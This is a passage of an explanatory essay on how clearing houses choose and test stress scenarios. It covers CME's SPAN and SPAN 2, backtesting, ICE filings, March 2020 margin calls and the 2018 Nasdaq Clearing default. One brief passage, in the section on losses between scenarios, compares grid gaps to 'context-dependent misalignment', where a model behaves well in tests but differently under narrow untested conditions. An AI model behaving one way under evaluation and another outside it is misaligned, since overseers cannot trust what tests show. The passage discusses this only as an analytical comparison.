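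The two extreme scenarios do not raise the margin on a plain futures position. In the earlier coffee example, Lee had bought 100 tonnes of grade A, and the CCP assumed that its price could move by at most $200 a tonne. With that as the scan range, Lee loses $20,000 in scenarios 13 and 14. Scenario 16 is a fall of $600 a tonne, which would cost Lee $60,000, but SPAN counts only 30% of this, or $18,000. Lee's margin therefore stays at $20,000. The extreme move is three times the scan range, so for such a position SPAN always counts 90% of the loss from a full scan-range move.

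The $600 fall is the same one that violated the CCP's assumptions in the earlier example. SPAN's list would have included it, but the CCP would still have been $40,000 short, because listing a scenario fully protects a CCP only if the CCP also collects enough money to cover the loss.

The extreme scenarios matter for options. Suppose Chen has sold options that let buyers purchase 100 tonnes of coffee at $300 above today's price. Measured by what Chen would owe if the options expired now, the loss is zero after a $200 rise and $30,000 after a $600 rise. SPAN counts $9,000 of the $30,000 loss, and would count none of it without scenario 15.

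If the strike were $700 above today's price, all sixteen scenarios would show no loss on this basis. CME Group's *SPAN Generates 16 Risk Scenarios, Shocking Price and Volatility* explains that such options can show little or no risk in all sixteen scenarios yet still produce large losses, so the CCP applies a minimum charge. The NRC similarly advises using a pessimistic estimate for known omissions from a risk model. The minimum charge works because CME knows which positions have more risk than the scenarios show.

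### What has replaced SPAN

CME has spent years replacing SPAN with SPAN 2, which relies much more on simulated losses from past market moves. In its *Reminder* (2023), CME Group said the migration of the energy products covered by the change would finish on 20 October 2023. Equity products had moved by December 2024, according to CME Group (2024). The company's head of clearing told FOW (2025), a trade publication, that interest rate and foreign exchange products would follow in 2026, with agricultural products and metals last. In a June notice, CME Group (2026) still referred to products under the original SPAN. CME Group (2026) planned to open a clearing house for US government bonds on 7 December 2026, using SPAN 2 from the start. Other exchanges have made similar changes. For example, OpenGamma, a margin software company, reports that Intercontinental Exchange (ICE) has moved its US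 equity index futures to its own model.

CME Group's *SPAN 2 Methodology and Functionality* gives the basic formula:

margin = x × historical risk + (1 − x) × stress risk + liquidity charge + concentration charge

The last two terms cover the cost of selling a defaulter's position, which is higher when the position is large or has few buyers. The weight x sets how much the stress scenarios count. For example, if historical risk were $100, stress risk $180 and x 0.75, the first two terms would total $120. SPAN 2 therefore also counts only part of the stress losses.

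The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change to Adopt CMESC Margin Policy* (2026) describes how the new bond clearing house will calculate each part. The model calculates historical risk from at least five years of past moves, scaled up or down to match current volatility. A floor keeps margin from falling too far in calm periods. For stress risk, the model uses unscaled past moves, older periods of stress and hypothetical scenarios. Margin is meant to cover at least 99% of price changes over a close-out period of at least two business days.

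To find older stress periods, CME searches for times when a varied set of bond portfolios would have lost heavily, and for times when interest rates, or the gaps between them, moved by extreme amounts. Unlike the first search, the second doesn't depend on which portfolios the staff thought to include, so it may find dangers to portfolios that nobody holds yet. A staff working group chooses the hypothetical scenarios, so the new model still depends on what people can imagine.

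Central counterparties can also adjust how severe those scenarios are. In August 2026, CME Group (2026) announced that it would reduce the hypothetical stresses for some equity products and change how it calculates the volatility floor for equities. It expected these changes to raise or lower the margin on most portfolios by less than 10%.

### Choosing the stress scenarios

The main international rules are the *Principles for financial market infrastructures*, published in 2012 by two committees of central banks and securities regulators (CPMI-IOSCO). CPMI-IOSCO's *Public quantitative disclosure standards for central counterparties* (2026) still refer to them. Under the principles, a central counterparty should use "extreme but plausible" scenarios, including the largest relevant price swings on record, changes in yield curves, several defaults, and simultaneous trouble in funding and asset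 markets. It should also use forward-looking scenarios. According to further guidance from 2017, historical data may not contain the extreme conditions a central counterparty will face in future.

Under that guidance, a CCP should also consider scenarios in which normally unrelated products move together and products that normally move together diverge. This kind of divergence hurt the coffee CCP when grade A fell and grade B rose. The shocks within a scenario should still be plausible in combination, but a CCP that rules out unusual combinations as implausible may remove scenarios it needs.

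The EU's 2013 technical standards were more specific. They required a CCP to include extreme market moves from the past 30 years, or as far back as reliable data went, and to justify to its regulator any that it left out as implausible. The CCP also had to construct possible future scenarios and recognise that historical correlations might break down. Requiring a reason for each omission is useful because it makes the CCP defend part of its claim that its scenarios are complete. But the rule cannot make it justify leaving out events that are not in the record, and older events drop out of the 30-year window, as the October 1987 stock market crash did in 2017.

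CME Group tries to make "extreme but plausible" precise. It recommends shocks at a confidence level of at least 99.9%. For daily moves in a single product, prices exceed the 99.9% level about once in four years of trading. It rejects a worst-case standard for CCPs that clear several unrelated products, because farm products, energy, interest rates, shares and metals are very unlikely to suffer their worst losses together. It also adjusts past shocks to current conditions. For example, it considers a sudden move of 2.5 percentage points implausible when the interest rate is 0.3%, but less so when the rate is 4%. This keeps the fund affordable, but the scenarios depend on current conditions being a good guide to what can happen next.

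ICE Clear Europe, a London clearing house, combines these ideas in its scenarios for credit default swaps, which are contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. An order in the Federal Register (2021) describes these scenarios. Historical scenarios reproduce episodes such as the 2008–2009 credit crisis and the market moves around the Lehman bankruptcy. One hypothetical scenario takes, for each risk, the larger of the shocks from the 2008–2009 crisis and the later Western European credit crisis. In others, prices in different sectors and countries move in opposite directions. "Extreme market" scenarios, some with shocks twice as large, test the model under conditions the CCP does not expect to see.

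The same order added scenarios based on the COVID-19 market moves of February to April 2020. These scenarios will help if something similar happens again, but they were not on the list when those moves happened.

### Historical and hypothetical scenarios compared

NERA, a consulting firm, compared historical and hypothetical scenarios for the inspector general of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American derivatives regulator. Two groups of CFTC staff had developed stress tests for central counterparties (CCPs) and their members, separate from the tests that CCPs run themselves.

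The Chicago Group built eleven hypothetical scenarios for its test of November 2016. For most products, it used a price shock at least as large as any one-day move in the previous 30 years. It took the direction of each shock from eleven real dates between 1999 and 2015. In one scenario, investors sell shares and buy safer assets, so share prices fall while interest rate futures rise. In another, financial firms need cash and sell both kinds of asset. Every combination of directions had occurred before, but never with shocks this large in all products at once.

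The Margin Model Group built scenarios from the actual price changes on eleven trading days after Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008. It took both the directions and the sizes of those changes from the same days, so the scenarios preserved how prices had moved together. The scenarios also included changes in the shape of the yield curve, which shows interest rates for loans of different lengths.

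NERA Economic Consulting generally preferred the historical method. It found the Chicago Group's scenarios more extreme than plausible, as the group itself acknowledged, and criticised its case-by-case changes to the shocks. For example, the group reduced the largest shock to share futures from a 28.6% fall to a 20% fall, arguing that electronic trading and rules that halt trading after large falls had made another crash like 1987 extremely unlikely. NERA thought such explanations generally reasonable but wanted a consistent method behind them. The case for the smaller shock also depends on those trading rules working when needed.

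NERA objects to implausible scenarios partly on grounds of cost and credibility. But if the aim is a complete list, a scenario that is too severe does less harm than one that is missing. The Chicago Group took its combinations from eleven dates over sixteen years. The Margin Model Group took its combinations from a few weeks of one crisis, so a portfolio that happened to do well in those weeks would look safe. NERA notes that the group could add other crises, and the staff recognised that different crises produce different correlations.

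The Chicago Group had a serious gap of its own, because it assumed that all interest rates on a yield curve would move by the same amount. Suppose a bank gains $1m for each hundredth of a percentage point that the ten-year rate rises, and loses $1m for each hundredth that the five-year rate rises. If both rise by 0.6 percentage points, the bank breaks even. If the five-year rate rises by 0.3 points and the ten-year rate by 0.2, it loses $10m. Making the shock ten times larger would not reveal this loss, because the two rates would still move by the same amount.

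Neither test included forward-looking scenarios or allowed for indirect effects such as a fall in the value of the collateral. Running both tests would therefore not have fixed these omissions.

### When a list is enough

A short list of scenarios can bound the loss from every possible market move if the loss is *convex* in the market moves and every possible move lies within the region whose corners are on the list.

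A loss is convex if blending two market moves never produces a bigger loss than the same blend of the two losses. Halfway between a move that costs $10 and one that costs $20, for example, the loss can be at most $15. Any move x inside the region is a weighted average of the corners x₁ to xₙ, with weights w₁ to wₙ that are not negative and add up to one. If L is the loss, then:

L(x) ≤ w₁L(x₁) + … + wₙL(xₙ) ≤ the largest of L(x₁), …, L(xₙ)

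Because the loss is convex, the loss from any move in the region is at most a weighted average of the losses at the corners, and an average cannot exceed its largest member. The worst loss must therefore occur at a corner. Since the corners are all listed, none of the infinitely many unlisted moves in the region can cause a larger loss than the worst listed one.

The coffee CCP can use this argument. The CCP assumes that each grade moves by at most $200 and that the two moves differ by at most $50. These limits form a region with six corners. At three of them, grades A and B rise by $200 and $200, $200 and $150, or $150 and $200. At the other three, they fall by the same amounts. Futures have convex losses, because each dollar of price movement costs or earns the same amount. Checking these six scenarios therefore gives the worst loss within these limits for every portfolio of futures on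 the two grades, including $20,000 for Lee and $5,000 for Ortiz, who had bought grade A and sold grade B.

When grade A fell by $150 and grade B rose by $150, Ortiz lost $30,000. The mathematics was still correct, but the move was outside the region. The CCP could have dropped its limit on the gap and used the four corners where each grade moves by $200 in either direction. Ortiz's worst loss would then have been $40,000. Margin set at that level would have covered the actual loss, but Ortiz would have had to post eight times as much.

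Independent limits on many products also create very many corners. Two products have four, ten have 1,024, and thirty have more than a billion. A computer can find the worst corner for a portfolio of futures without checking them all, but a CCP that charged enough margin to cover it would be assuming that every position takes its largest loss at once, a standard that CME Group rejects.

### A loss between the scenarios

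The corner argument can fail for options even when the price stays within the assumed region. Someone who has only sold options still has a convex loss, but someone who has bought them may lose most when the price does not move, which SPAN's first two scenarios can detect. If someone has both bought and sold options, the worst loss can fall almost anywhere.

Suppose that when a price rises by x dollars, a trader loses

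L(x) = max(0, 10 − 10|x − 3|)

The CCP checks rises of $0, $2, $4 and $6, and the trader loses nothing in any of them. But the trader loses $10 if the rise is $3, which is smaller than two of the rises the CCP checked. A list that includes the largest possible move can therefore miss the largest loss.

A trader could create this position with ordinary options to buy, by selling ten with a strike $2 above today's price, buying twenty at $3 above and selling ten at $4 above. At expiry, the losses would follow exactly this pattern, before counting what the trader paid or received for the options. Before expiry, the peak would be lower and wider, so a grid would be more likely to detect it.

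The CCP can bound the missing loss if it knows how quickly losses can change. Let m be the largest possible change in the loss for each dollar of price movement, and h the gap between the prices it checks. Every price in the range is within h/2 of a checked price, so:

worst loss in the range ≤ worst checked loss + m × h/2

Here m is 10 and h is 2, so an unchecked loss could be as high as $10, and the loss at $3 is exactly that. Checking prices every 50 cents would reduce the allowance to $2.50. For options, this limit can be calculated from the trader's holdings, but the bound doesn't cover prices outside the range.

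AI developers have no comparable limit for what Anthropic calls context-dependent misalignment, which appears only under narrow conditions. A model might behave well in tests on either side of those conditions. There is no agreed way to measure the distance between two situations, and no known limit on how much a model's behaviour can change between them.

A trader who knows the scenario grid can also look for gaps in it. CME Group warns that publishing stress scenarios in full could let traders arrange their portfolios to look safe. It adds that if regulators made every CCP use the same scenarios, all of them could be unprepared for the same unanticipated shock. Both concerns are reasonable, though secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find the gaps before a trader does.

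### Lists behind other measures of risk

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath, 1999) showed that many sophisticated measures of risk amount to a list of scenarios, so a CCP that adopts one may still face these problems.

They called a measure of risk *coherent* if it meets four conditions. A position that does at least as well in every outcome must not need more capital. Adding a dollar of cash must reduce the requirement by a dollar. Doubling a position must double the requirement. And two positions together must not need more capital than they would separately. For a finite set of outcomes, and ignoring interest, they proved that every coherent measure has the form

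risk = max over P in 𝒫 of the expected loss under P

Each P assigns a probability to every outcome, and 𝒫 is a set of these assignments, called *generalised scenarios*. An ordinary scenario is a generalised scenario that gives one outcome a probability of 100%. SPAN's core calculation fits this form. Its first fourteen scenarios are ordinary, and counting 30% of the loss from an extreme move is the same as giving that move a 30% chance and no move a 70% chance.

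Margin based on a percentile, such as the 99% level, can fail the fourth condition. Suppose each of two independent loans has a 0.8% chance of losing $100. Neither loan requires capital at the 99% level, because its chance of a loss is below 1%. Together they have about a 1.6% chance of a loss, so the pair requires $100. SPAN 2 uses percentiles, so it does not necessarily treat combined positions better than SPAN did, even though it is more sophisticated.

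The theorem assumes a fixed set of outcomes, and each generalised scenario distributes probability only among them, so the risk measure cannot account for an outcome outside the set. If the set contains only coffee prices, no generalised scenario can assign any probability to the failure of the bank that holds the CCP's cash. Adding more generalised scenarios over the same set would not lead the CCP to collect any money against that loss.

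## How central counterparties test and revise scenarios

A CCP collects money only against the outcomes in its risk model, so it needs a way to notice outcomes the model omits. Its staff run several kinds of test, some daily, and revise the scenarios when a test or the market exposes a weakness. Public filings describe this work closely at two sister companies that have cleared credit default swaps, ICE Clear Credit and ICE Clear Europe. ICE Clear Credit still clears them in the United States. ICE Clear Europe stopped in October 2023 (*Cessation of clearing of CDS Contracts*, 2023), but the filings cover some of its procedures in more detail.

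### What a backtest can show

A *backtest* compares past margin requirements with the losses that followed. If a loss is larger than the margin, the CCP records a breach. The SEC, the US securities regulator, requires ICE Clear Credit to run a backtest at least once a day, as its *Order Approving Proposed Rule Change Relating to the ICC Back-Testing Framework* (2024) explains.

A CCP that aims for 99% coverage and needs one day to close out a position should expect about 2.5 breaches in 250 trading days. Many more would suggest that margin is too low, but a year with none does not prove that margin is high enough. If each day independently has a probability p of a breach, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)²⁵⁰. This chance is 5% when p is about 1.2%, so with 95% confidence the CCP can rule out only breach rates above about 1.2%. To rule out rates above 1%, it would need 299 days without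 a breach.

Many firms grade their backtests with the Basel traffic light system, which bank supervisors devised. In its usual form, up to four breaches in 250 days is green, five to nine is yellow, and ten or more is red. A margin model with a true breach rate of 2%, twice the target, would have about a 44% chance of a green grade.

A year of data provides less evidence when closing out a position takes longer. ICE Clear Europe allowed five days for members' own positions in credit default swaps. A year has only 50 separate five-day periods, and 50 periods without a breach would rule out only breach rates above about 5.8%. ICE Clear Europe (2022) told its American regulator that it therefore also used overlapping periods. If a new period starts every day, a year yields about 250 results, but one bad day falls within five of them and may cause five breaches. The traffic light system assumes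 that breaches are independent, so the company corrected the count when breaches followed one another within the same five days. The correction removes duplicates but does not add to the year's 50 separate periods.

Backtests are even weaker evidence about the default fund's stress scenarios. A CCP that sets a shock at CME Group's 99.9% level would need about 12 years without a larger daily move to show, with 95% confidence, that such moves occur less than 0.1% of the time.

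All these figures assume that tomorrow's price moves come from the same distribution as past ones. In early 2020 that assumption failed within weeks for the standard margin model that banks use for derivatives they don't clear through a CCP. The *Review of margining practices* (2022), by BCBS, CPMI and IOSCO, reports that the breach rate among surveyed firms was below 1% in February, above 5% in March and below 2% in April. The average breach grew from less than $5m in February to more than $100m in March, so a good backtest in February would have been badly wrong about March.

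The backtest can also contain an error. ICE Clear Credit clears options on credit default swap indices, some of which expire during the close-out period. Until 2024, its backtest recorded zero profit or loss on options that expired with value, so these positions could not contribute to a breach however much their sellers owed. The company now calculates the actual gain or loss. The error was in the rule that turned prices into losses, so more price data would not have revealed it.

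### Tests that do not wait for a loss

In a *sensitivity test*, staff change an assumption and see how much the results change. According to an SEC document, ICE Clear Europe tested its margin models this way at least monthly, and more often when markets became volatile or members' positions changed significantly.

ICE Clear Credit tests its sensitivity to interest rates by shifting the whole euro yield curve up and then down. It used to base the size of the shift on the Western European credit crisis of 2011–2012. Interest rates moved more sharply during the inflation of 2022 and 2023, and the company now uses that period instead. The SEC's *Order Approving Proposed Rule Change Relating to the Stress Testing Framework* (2023) approved the change, which corrected an ordinary error, since a shock on the list had been too small. The test still moves every interest rate by the same amount, as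 the CFTC's Chicago Group did in its stress test. This simplification matters less for ICE Clear Credit, because the value of a credit default swap depends mainly on the borrower's credit.

In a *reverse stress test*, staff start from a failure and search for conditions that would produce it. Suppose the coffee CCP has a default fund of $30,000. Ortiz, who has bought 100 tonnes of grade A and sold 100 tonnes of grade B, has posted $5,000 in margin, so a loss of $35,000 would use up both the margin and the fund. He would lose that much if grade A fell by $175 a tonne while grade B rose by $175. Each move is within the CCP's limit of $200, but the ordinary scenarios leave out the combination because they allow the gap between the two prices to move by only $50. The staff will find it only if they drop the $50 limit for the search. Even without that limit, the search would cover only losses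 from coffee prices.

ICE Clear Europe did something similar for credit default swaps, where one of the main dangers is several borrowers defaulting at once. According to the Federal Register, its staff assumed defaults in up to five groups of related borrowers, involving up to five clearing members. They then moved credit spreads (the yearly price of protection against default) on the surviving borrowers enough to empty the default fund. This let them estimate how much the fund could withstand, but only against defaults and changes in spreads.

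When the company began clearing a new kind of risk, its staff also built portfolios that imitated certain trading strategies and backtested them, whether or not any member held such portfolios. This can expose a weakness before a real trader's default does.

Independent validators also check the models. ICE Clear Europe revised the description of its risk model in 2021 partly to act on a validator's findings. ICE Clear Credit has proposed changes to its collateral rules for the same reason, according to FindKnowDo's *ICE Clear Credit Proposes Updates to Collateral Risk Management Framework*. A validator has less reason than the modellers to defend an assumption, but one who checks only the model as written may still accept the modellers' view of what can happen.

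### Who can change the list, and how fast

At ICE Clear Europe, the clearing risk department proposed changes to the scenarios. To add one, it needed approval from the company's Model Oversight Committee but not from the board. To remove one, it first had to analyse whether the removal was significant, and a separate risk oversight department reviewed the analysis. A significant removal needed approval from the board or a committee acting for it. Stricter rules for removal are sensible, since a missing scenario does more harm than an unnecessary one. Risk staff from the clearing members reviewed the scenarios' parameters in a working group, but the SEC describes their role as giving guidance.

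ICE Clear Credit's board risk committee advises on adding, changing and retiring scenarios, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2025). The committee reviews the stress testing framework at least once a year, and the full board must approve it every year.

In January 2026 the company won approval for scenarios based on the market turmoil around new American tariffs in the second quarter of 2025. The SEC's *Order Approving Proposed Rule Change Relating to the ICC Stress Testing Framework* (2026) lists three versions of the episode: as it happened, with extra defaults and losses added, and with larger market moves. Because all of these scenarios start from the same three months, the list looks more varied than it is.

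The dates of three revisions show where the time goes:

| Revision | Market moves | CCP filed | SEC approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 scenarios (ICE Clear Europe) | February–April 2020 | 23 February 2021 | 16 April 2021 |
| Larger euro interest rate shock (ICE Clear Credit) | From 2022, still continuing when filed | 8 August 2023 | 25 September 2023 |
| Tariff scenarios (ICE Clear Credit) | April–June 2025 | 1 December 2025 | 26 January 2026 |

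The SEC's review took seven or eight weeks each time. For the COVID-19 and tariff scenarios, most of the delay came before the filings. ICE Clear Europe filed about ten months after the end of the period it used, and ICE Clear Credit filed five months after.

Some changes can take effect much sooner. The SEC's *ICE Clear Credit LLC Rulemaking* page lists a change to the company's model validation framework that took effect on filing in September 2026. Under CFTC rules, ICE Clear Europe could self-certify that its 2022 backtesting changes complied with the law and put them into effect after ten business days.

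The dates may overstate the delay, because a CCP can study a new scenario before writing it into its policy. Several of the 2021 amendments only described what ICE Clear Europe already did. Margin models also react to volatile prices within days, without anyone adding a scenario.

### March 2020

The start of the COVID-19 pandemic was the hardest test CCPs had faced since the financial crisis of 2007–2009. In March 2020, the main American, European and British share indices fell to more than 30% below their recent peaks. The VIX index, which measures how much investors expect US share prices to swing, rose by 400% between February and mid-March. CCPs coped well outside the oil market, where a different kind of problem arose in April.

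According to Hedgeweek, the rating agency Fitch found 115% more margin breaches in the first quarter than in the previous quarter. Their total value was 450% higher, so the average breach was about 2.6 times as large. *Cleared Derivatives Markets*, by CFTC staff, reports many more breaches on individual products, but breaches on whole portfolios stayed well within tolerances. This suggests that positions meant to offset each other mostly continued to do so.

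Breaches were generally less than 15% of the default fund, according to BCBS, CPMI and IOSCO, with a peak of 30% at CCPs that clear debt securities. If a member with such a breach had defaulted, the fund could have covered the excess loss several times over. *COVID-19 and CCP Risk Management Frameworks* (2021), a survey of CCPs by the derivatives trade association ISDA, found only three defaults or close-outs, none of which threatened financial stability. No major CCP declared a default or used its default fund in the first quarter, according to *Clearing banks show they’ve learned lessons of the past*, an article on the trade news site Risk.net.

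This is good evidence that default funds were large enough for that month's price moves, but weaker evidence that they would be large enough if prices moved violently and the largest members failed at the same time, which is the situation the funds exist for. Central banks and governments also intervened on an enormous scale, which BCBS, CPMI and IOSCO say is why the stress was fairly short.

When the regulators surveyed CCPs after March 2020, 79% of clearing services had neither changed nor considered changing their margin methods or their procedures for margin calls during the day. But SwapClear, the interest rate swap service of the London clearing house LCH, soon faced a worse case. Its largest potential breach was £558m in early 2020, about three times the previous record, and £698m after the British government's mini-budget of September 2022, according to The Full FX's *Margin Rules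 Solve for One Risk…And Exacerbate Another*.

The scenarios failed more clearly in 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine led to turmoil in commodity markets. The Asian Banker's *BCBS, CPMI and IOSCO analyse margining dynamics in centrally cleared commodities markets* reports that the turmoil exceeded some of the largest shocks in the scenarios CCPs had used to size their default funds. Those funds had looked ample in March 2020, but only against that month's shocks. After the 2022 turmoil, some CCPs began to change their stress tests.

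### Did margin calls make the stress worse?

CCPs protected themselves in March 2020 partly by demanding far more money from traders. Some of it was *variation margin*, which traders pay as their positions lose value. Derivatives CCPs pass this money on to the traders who have gained. Daily calls for variation margin rose from about $25bn in February to a peak of $140bn on 9 March. Initial margin requirements rose by about $300bn, or 40%, over the month. Initial margin stays at the CCP, so the increase left traders with less cash and fewer easily sold assets.

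Initial margin at ten large clearing houses grew by 48%, from $563.6bn at the end of 2019 to $833.9bn three months later, according to figures from the Futures Industry Association, a trade body, in Markets Media's *Initial margin requirements doubled in first quarter*. The association argued that this contributed to an "abrupt and disorderly" dash for cash, IFR's *March turmoil fuels debate over clearinghouse margin calls* reports. The Bank of England reached a similar view about variation margin. British CCPs' daily calls were about five times their usual size, and some firms seemed not to have enough cash to meet them, according to Markets Media's *Market discusses CCP margin levels*. ISDA concluded that rising initial margin worsened the stress at certain points.

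Clearing houses defended their models. LCH's *Stability during market uncertainty* argued that the company's margin models had performed well without raising requirements unnecessarily. BCBS, CPMI and IOSCO support the clearing houses in part, saying that margin calls were neither the only nor the main cause of the dash for cash.

Another of their findings supports the critics. They asked CCPs to calculate what each day's margin would have been if traders had kept their positions from the beginning of March. Margin on these unchanged positions rose about as much as actual margin did, so most of the increase came from volatile prices and the models' reaction to them rather than from traders taking on new risks.

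Uncleared derivatives show what might have happened if CCPs had used slower models. The standard model for these contracts is designed to react less to volatility. The initial margin that regulators require on them rose only slightly, from an average of $47.5bn in February to $50.7bn in March, but the model's breach rate rose from below 1% to above 5%. A CCP that wants to avoid both sudden calls and frequent breaches has to charge more margin in calm periods, which makes trading more expensive all the time.

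CCPs disagree on how fast margin should be allowed to rise. About 40% had stated a limit, ranging from 25% to 80% over five days. In March 2020, some small CCPs raised their requirements by more than 150% in five days, and some of the largest by more than 50%.

This dispute matters for the scenario list because a typical stress scenario takes price moves as given. If margin calls force traders to sell, and their sales push prices down further, the CCP's own safeguards affect how bad the scenario becomes. Most traders avoided fire sales in March 2020, partly because central banks supported the markets where they borrow. That month is therefore a poor guide to how strong the effect would be without such support.

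Clearing members also had difficulty predicting margin calls and checking the models behind them. Only 46% of the clearing firms in the regulators' survey said they had the data and tools to estimate a CCP's margin call before it arrived. ISDA found that members did not get timely information about backtesting breaches, so they could not easily tell whether a model was starting to fail.

### Supervisors' tests and international standards

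A supervisor can apply the same scenario to many CCPs at once. This can reveal a danger that no single CCP would see, such as a bank defaulting at every one of the several CCPs it belongs to. The CFTC's 2016 tests, which NERA reviewed, were an early attempt at testing from outside.

The EU's securities regulator, ESMA, has since developed a broader exercise. For its fifth stress test, ESMA (2023) planned to cover CCPs in the EU and the foreign CCPs that matter most to it. The credit test examines losses from defaults, the concentration test the cost of selling very large positions, and the liquidity test whether a CCP would have cash when payments fall due. ESMA also included reverse stress tests and, for the first time, climate risk. Climate risk is a source of loss that the earlier exercises did not examine, so adding it changes the list more fundamentally than enlarging an existing price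 shock. The addition also shows that a supervisor's list can be incomplete for years.

International work since March 2020 has concentrated on margin. A 2022 review by BCBS, CPMI and IOSCO identified six areas for further work: the transparency of margin models, traders' readiness to meet margin calls, gaps in regulators' data, the handling of variation margin, how quickly initial margin responds to stress in cleared markets, and how quickly it responds in uncleared markets. The three bodies published final reports on these areas in January 2025, which IOSCO announced in *Global standard-setting bodies publish three Final Reports on margin* (2025). None of the six areas deals directly with how CCPs choose their stress scenarios.

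## Nordic power prices in September 2018

On 10 September 2018, the Norwegian power trader Einar Aas failed to pay a margin call in full at Nasdaq Clearing, a Swedish central counterparty (CCP). His portfolio represented less than 5% of the initial margin that Nasdaq held for commodities. Closing it out cost €114m more than his collateral, and other members covered most of the shortfall. *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (Bank for International Settlements, 2018) contrasts this with the failure of Lehman Brothers, which had interest rate swaps worth $9 trillion at a London CCP. Unwinding those swaps used only about a third of the margin.

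### A bet on the gap between two prices

Aas traded futures on Nordic and German electricity. German power was more expensive, and he bet that the gap would narrow. In effect he had bought Nordic power and sold German power, so, like Ortiz in the coffee example, he lost money only if the gap widened.

Nordic and German power prices often move together, partly because cables link the two markets. But Nordic countries rely heavily on hydropower, so rain affects their prices much more, while the cost of carbon emissions has more effect on German prices. After a hot, dry summer, Nordic reservoirs were at their lowest level in more than a decade, according to BloombergQuint's *Nordic Power Whale Losses Are Blow to World's Oldest Market*. Then forecasters predicted rain, which pushed Nordic prices down just as a rally in carbon allowances pushed German prices up.

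Nasdaq Clearing's *Further information regarding Member Default* (2018) gives daily figures for power for delivery in 2019. The gap widened on each of the five trading days before the default, by a total of €2.65 a megawatt-hour (MWh), and Aas met all his margin calls that week. On Monday 10 September it widened by another €5.56. The largest one-day change since 2011 had been €1.60, and Nasdaq's margin model covered changes of up to about €4.

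### How an assumed correlation shrinks the margin

Nasdaq set the margin on each contract to cover at least 99.2% of the two-day price moves of the previous 12 months, then added a 25% buffer. BIS reports that it also gave Aas a 50% discount on his combined Nordic and German positions because it assumed the two prices would keep moving in parallel.

Some discount is reasonable for offsetting positions. How large it should be depends on the correlation, ρ, which is 1 if the prices always move together, 0 if their moves are unrelated and −1 if they always move in opposite directions. Suppose that both prices have the same standard deviation, σ, and that the CCP sets margin at k standard deviations. Margin on the two contracts separately would be 2kσ. The gap between the prices has a standard deviation of σ√(2(1 − ρ)), so margin on the combined position would be kσ√(2(1 − ρ)). Dividing the second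 figure by the first gives:

share of the separate margins needed = √((1 − ρ)/2)

On these assumptions, a 50% discount is right if the correlation is 0.5. If the €4 that Nasdaq's model covered was the amount left after the discount, the two separate margins came to about €8 per MWh. The table shows how much of that €8 a CCP would need at different correlations.

| Correlation | Share of separate margins needed | Margin per MWh |
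|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22% | €1.79 |
| 0.5 | 50% | €4.00 |
| 0 | 71% | €5.66 |
| −0.5 | 87% | €6.93 |
| −1 | 100% | €8.00 |

If a CCP collects €4 in margin and the correlation then falls from 0.5 to zero, it needs another €1.66, or 41% more. A CCP that gives more credit for two prices moving together depends more on that continuing. If it assumes a correlation of 0.9, a fall to 0.5 more than doubles the margin it needs.

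Margin calculated as if the two prices were unrelated would have just covered the €5.56 move on 10 September. This is only an illustration, because Nasdaq has not published Aas's holdings or collateral, and the two prices may not have been equally volatile. One day's prices also cannot establish that the correlation had changed. The move may have been extremely unlikely under the old correlation, but Aas's margin was too small either way.

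Varma argues in *Lessons from the Nasdaq Clearing Default* that gaps between prices are much harder to model than the prices themselves. In his view, people in finance have learned a lot about volatility over the past few decades but still know little about how prices depend on each other.

### Would a larger shock have been enough?

Business Standard reports that Nasdaq called the move "a true 'Black Swan' event", meaning an extreme event that nobody saw coming, because it was 17 times the normal daily change. But margin is supposed to cover unusual days, so the better comparison is with the largest move the margin model covered. The actual move was only 39% larger than that.

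Nasdaq's model already included the gap, and either a shock of €5.56 instead of €4 or a discount of 30% instead of 50% would have covered the move. So this part of the failure was mostly the ordinary error of choosing too small a shock, even though it happened because two prices stopped moving together.

The larger number would still have been hard to justify in advance. A €4 shock was already two and a half times the largest daily change since 2011, so a CCP that looked only at the history of the gap would have had little reason to go higher. The causes of the two prices were a better guide, because rain can lower Nordic prices on the same day that a carbon rally raises German ones. Under international guidance published in 2017, CCPs were already expected to consider this kind of divergence.

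Margins fell short for other members besides Aas. *Nasdaq default came at time of mass margin breaches*, an article on Risk.net, counts 49 breaches among Nasdaq's clearing members as of the end of September. If the count covers a full year, it is weak evidence against the model, because 166 members, each with a 0.8% chance of a breach per day, would have about 330 breaches in a year of 250 trading days.

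### A position too large for its market

Even a price shock of the right size might not have covered the whole loss. The gap moved €1.56 per MWh further than the model covered. That excess alone would have caused a loss of €114m only if Aas had held a position of about 73 million MWh, or 73 terawatt-hours (TWh). In the first 11 days of September, Nasdaq cleared an average of 5.4 TWh of Nordic power and 0.54 TWh of German power a day. Such a position would have equalled about 13 days of all Nasdaq's Nordic clearing and 135 days of its German clearing, although German power also trades elsewhere.

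So either the position was enormous relative to the market, or much of the loss came from later price moves and the cost of getting someone to take it over, or both. If Aas had held 20 TWh, for example, the excess price move would account for about €31m of the loss, and the other €83m would have had other causes.

Aas blamed the size of his position, which he called "too big in relation to the market's liquidity" in a statement quoted in Zee Business' *Nordic power trader's loss costs Nasdaq and members 114 million euros*. BIS notes that he held a large share of a Nordic market whose volume had been shrinking for a decade, yet Nasdaq charged him no extra margin for this. The Norwegian regulator, which set the position limits, confirmed that he was within them when Nasdaq declared him in default.

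Nasdaq could have collected enough money by using an even larger price shock, about €9.70 for a position of 20 TWh. But a price shock charges every trader the same amount per MWh, including small traders whose positions would be easy to sell. A concentration charge, like the one in CME's SPAN 2, rises with the size of the position. The loss depended on both how far prices moved and how much one person held. Nasdaq's model included only the first, and a larger price shock would have hidden that omission without correcting it.

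### The auction

Nasdaq declared Aas in default at 8.20 on the morning of 11 September and held an auction that day and the next, inviting four of its 166 commodities members. According to the administrative court that later heard Nasdaq's appeal against its fine, Nasdaq offered contracts that mirrored the risk in Aas's portfolio, and the bidder who asked for the least money to enter into them won (Förvaltningsrätten i Stockholm, 2021). The winner took on the market risk, and Nasdaq kept Aas's contracts along with a set that roughly offset them.

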